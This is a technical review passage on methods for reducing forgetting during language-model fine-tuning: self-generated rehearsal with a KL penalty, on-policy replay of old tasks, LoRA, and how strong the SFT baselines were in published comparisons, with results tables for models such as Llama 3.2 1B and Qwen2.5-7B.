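A more direct way to preserve old abilities is to train on old data alongside the new. Developers often don't have the original pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompt a model with only the marker that opens a document and let it write. Even after instruction tuning, Llama 3.2 1B produced typical web text this way, including the start of a clinical trial report, an article about Cinderella and some Python code.

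During fine-tuning, they minimise

loss on the new data + λ · KL(π0‖π) on the generated text

This applies the same penalty to text that resembles the model's old data instead of to the demonstrations, so it acts directly on old behaviour. Since the text comes from π0, ordinary next-token training on it has the same average gradient as the penalty, but is noisier.

In a small demonstration, a two-million-parameter model learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without rehearsal, it lost each skill as it learned the next. It kept all four when it rehearsed the earlier tasks on examples it had generated itself.

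Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Rehearsal with the KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, whether the text came from Llama or from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Next-token training on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no rehearsal, probably because that text was new to Llama and gave it another distribution to learn. All three tests of old abilities were multiple-choice, so they could have missed larger losses in written answers.

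In English-to-Spanish experiments with tiny models, rehearsal kept forgetting low even at high learning rates, so the models could reach the target loss much faster. By default, each batch of rehearsal text was a quarter the size of the batch of new data.

### Rehearsal with answers to old tasks

If developers still have prompts from earlier tasks, they can reuse them instead. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the latest model answer the old prompts after each task. They score the answers, keep the best and mix them into the next task's demonstrations. The training is ordinary SFT, and the method adds one round of sampling per task.

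They tested this on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. The rehearsed answers amounted to 1% of the data for each new task. These are average scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where the first column follows from the other two:

| Method | Just after each task | After all eight | Average loss on the first seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.2 | 55.0 | 13.9 |
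| Rehearsal with the original answers | 66.3 | 62.6 | 4.3 |
| Rehearsal with the model's best answers | 67.5 | 65.5 | 2.3 |
| Rehearsal with its most confident answers | 66.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 |

All four methods learned about equally well, so the differences in the last column mostly reflect forgetting. Even a little rehearsal with the original answers removed more than two thirds of the forgetting, and using the model's own answers removed about half of the rest. Choosing answers by the model's confidence needs no answer key, but it can preserve confident mistakes. On one set of arithmetic problems, that version scored eight points lower than the one that checked answers.

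With ten times as much rehearsal, the advantage of the model's own answers shrank. The model lost an average of 0.7 points when rehearsing its own answers and 1.4 when rehearsing the original ones, but its final accuracy was slightly lower with its own answers, at 65.9% compared with 66.1%. When the researchers had it rehearse its worst answers, the loss rose to 3.5 points. This is evidence that the quality of the answers matters more than their source, because the model's own bad answers did worse than correct answers from outside. The abstract cites the result as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

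Chen and colleagues also tested SDFT, which forgot less but ended with lower accuracy, largely because it did not learn to summarise meetings well. However, they describe their version as SFT with an added KL term, which differs from the original method, so the result is weak evidence about SDFT itself. Their scores also cover only the eight tasks, so they do not measure whether the model lost abilities it had before the first one.

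### Low-rank adapters

Training only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, may reduce forgetting but doesn't guarantee it. Biderman and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA in their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA.

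### How strong were the SFT baselines?

Because a lower learning rate often removes most of the forgetting, a new method's advantage over SFT depends heavily on the settings SFT used.

| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | SFT learning rates in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT | A model that learns well from examples in its prompt | Seven, chosen for gain and retention by Joshi and colleagues |
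| PG-SFT | The starting model's token probabilities | Not varied |
| Anchored Learning | A finished SFT model | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ |
| Self-generated rehearsal | Text sampled from the starting model | Several, at equal new-task loss, in very small models |
| On-policy replay | Prompts from old tasks and a way to score answers | 10⁻⁵ only |

Only SDFT has been compared with SFT tuned for retention across a full range of settings, and it was clearly better only on the bar exam. PG-SFT and on-policy replay had larger advantages over SFT at equal gain, but against weaker baselines. However, on-policy replay also caused less forgetting than rehearsal with the original answers at the same learning rate.
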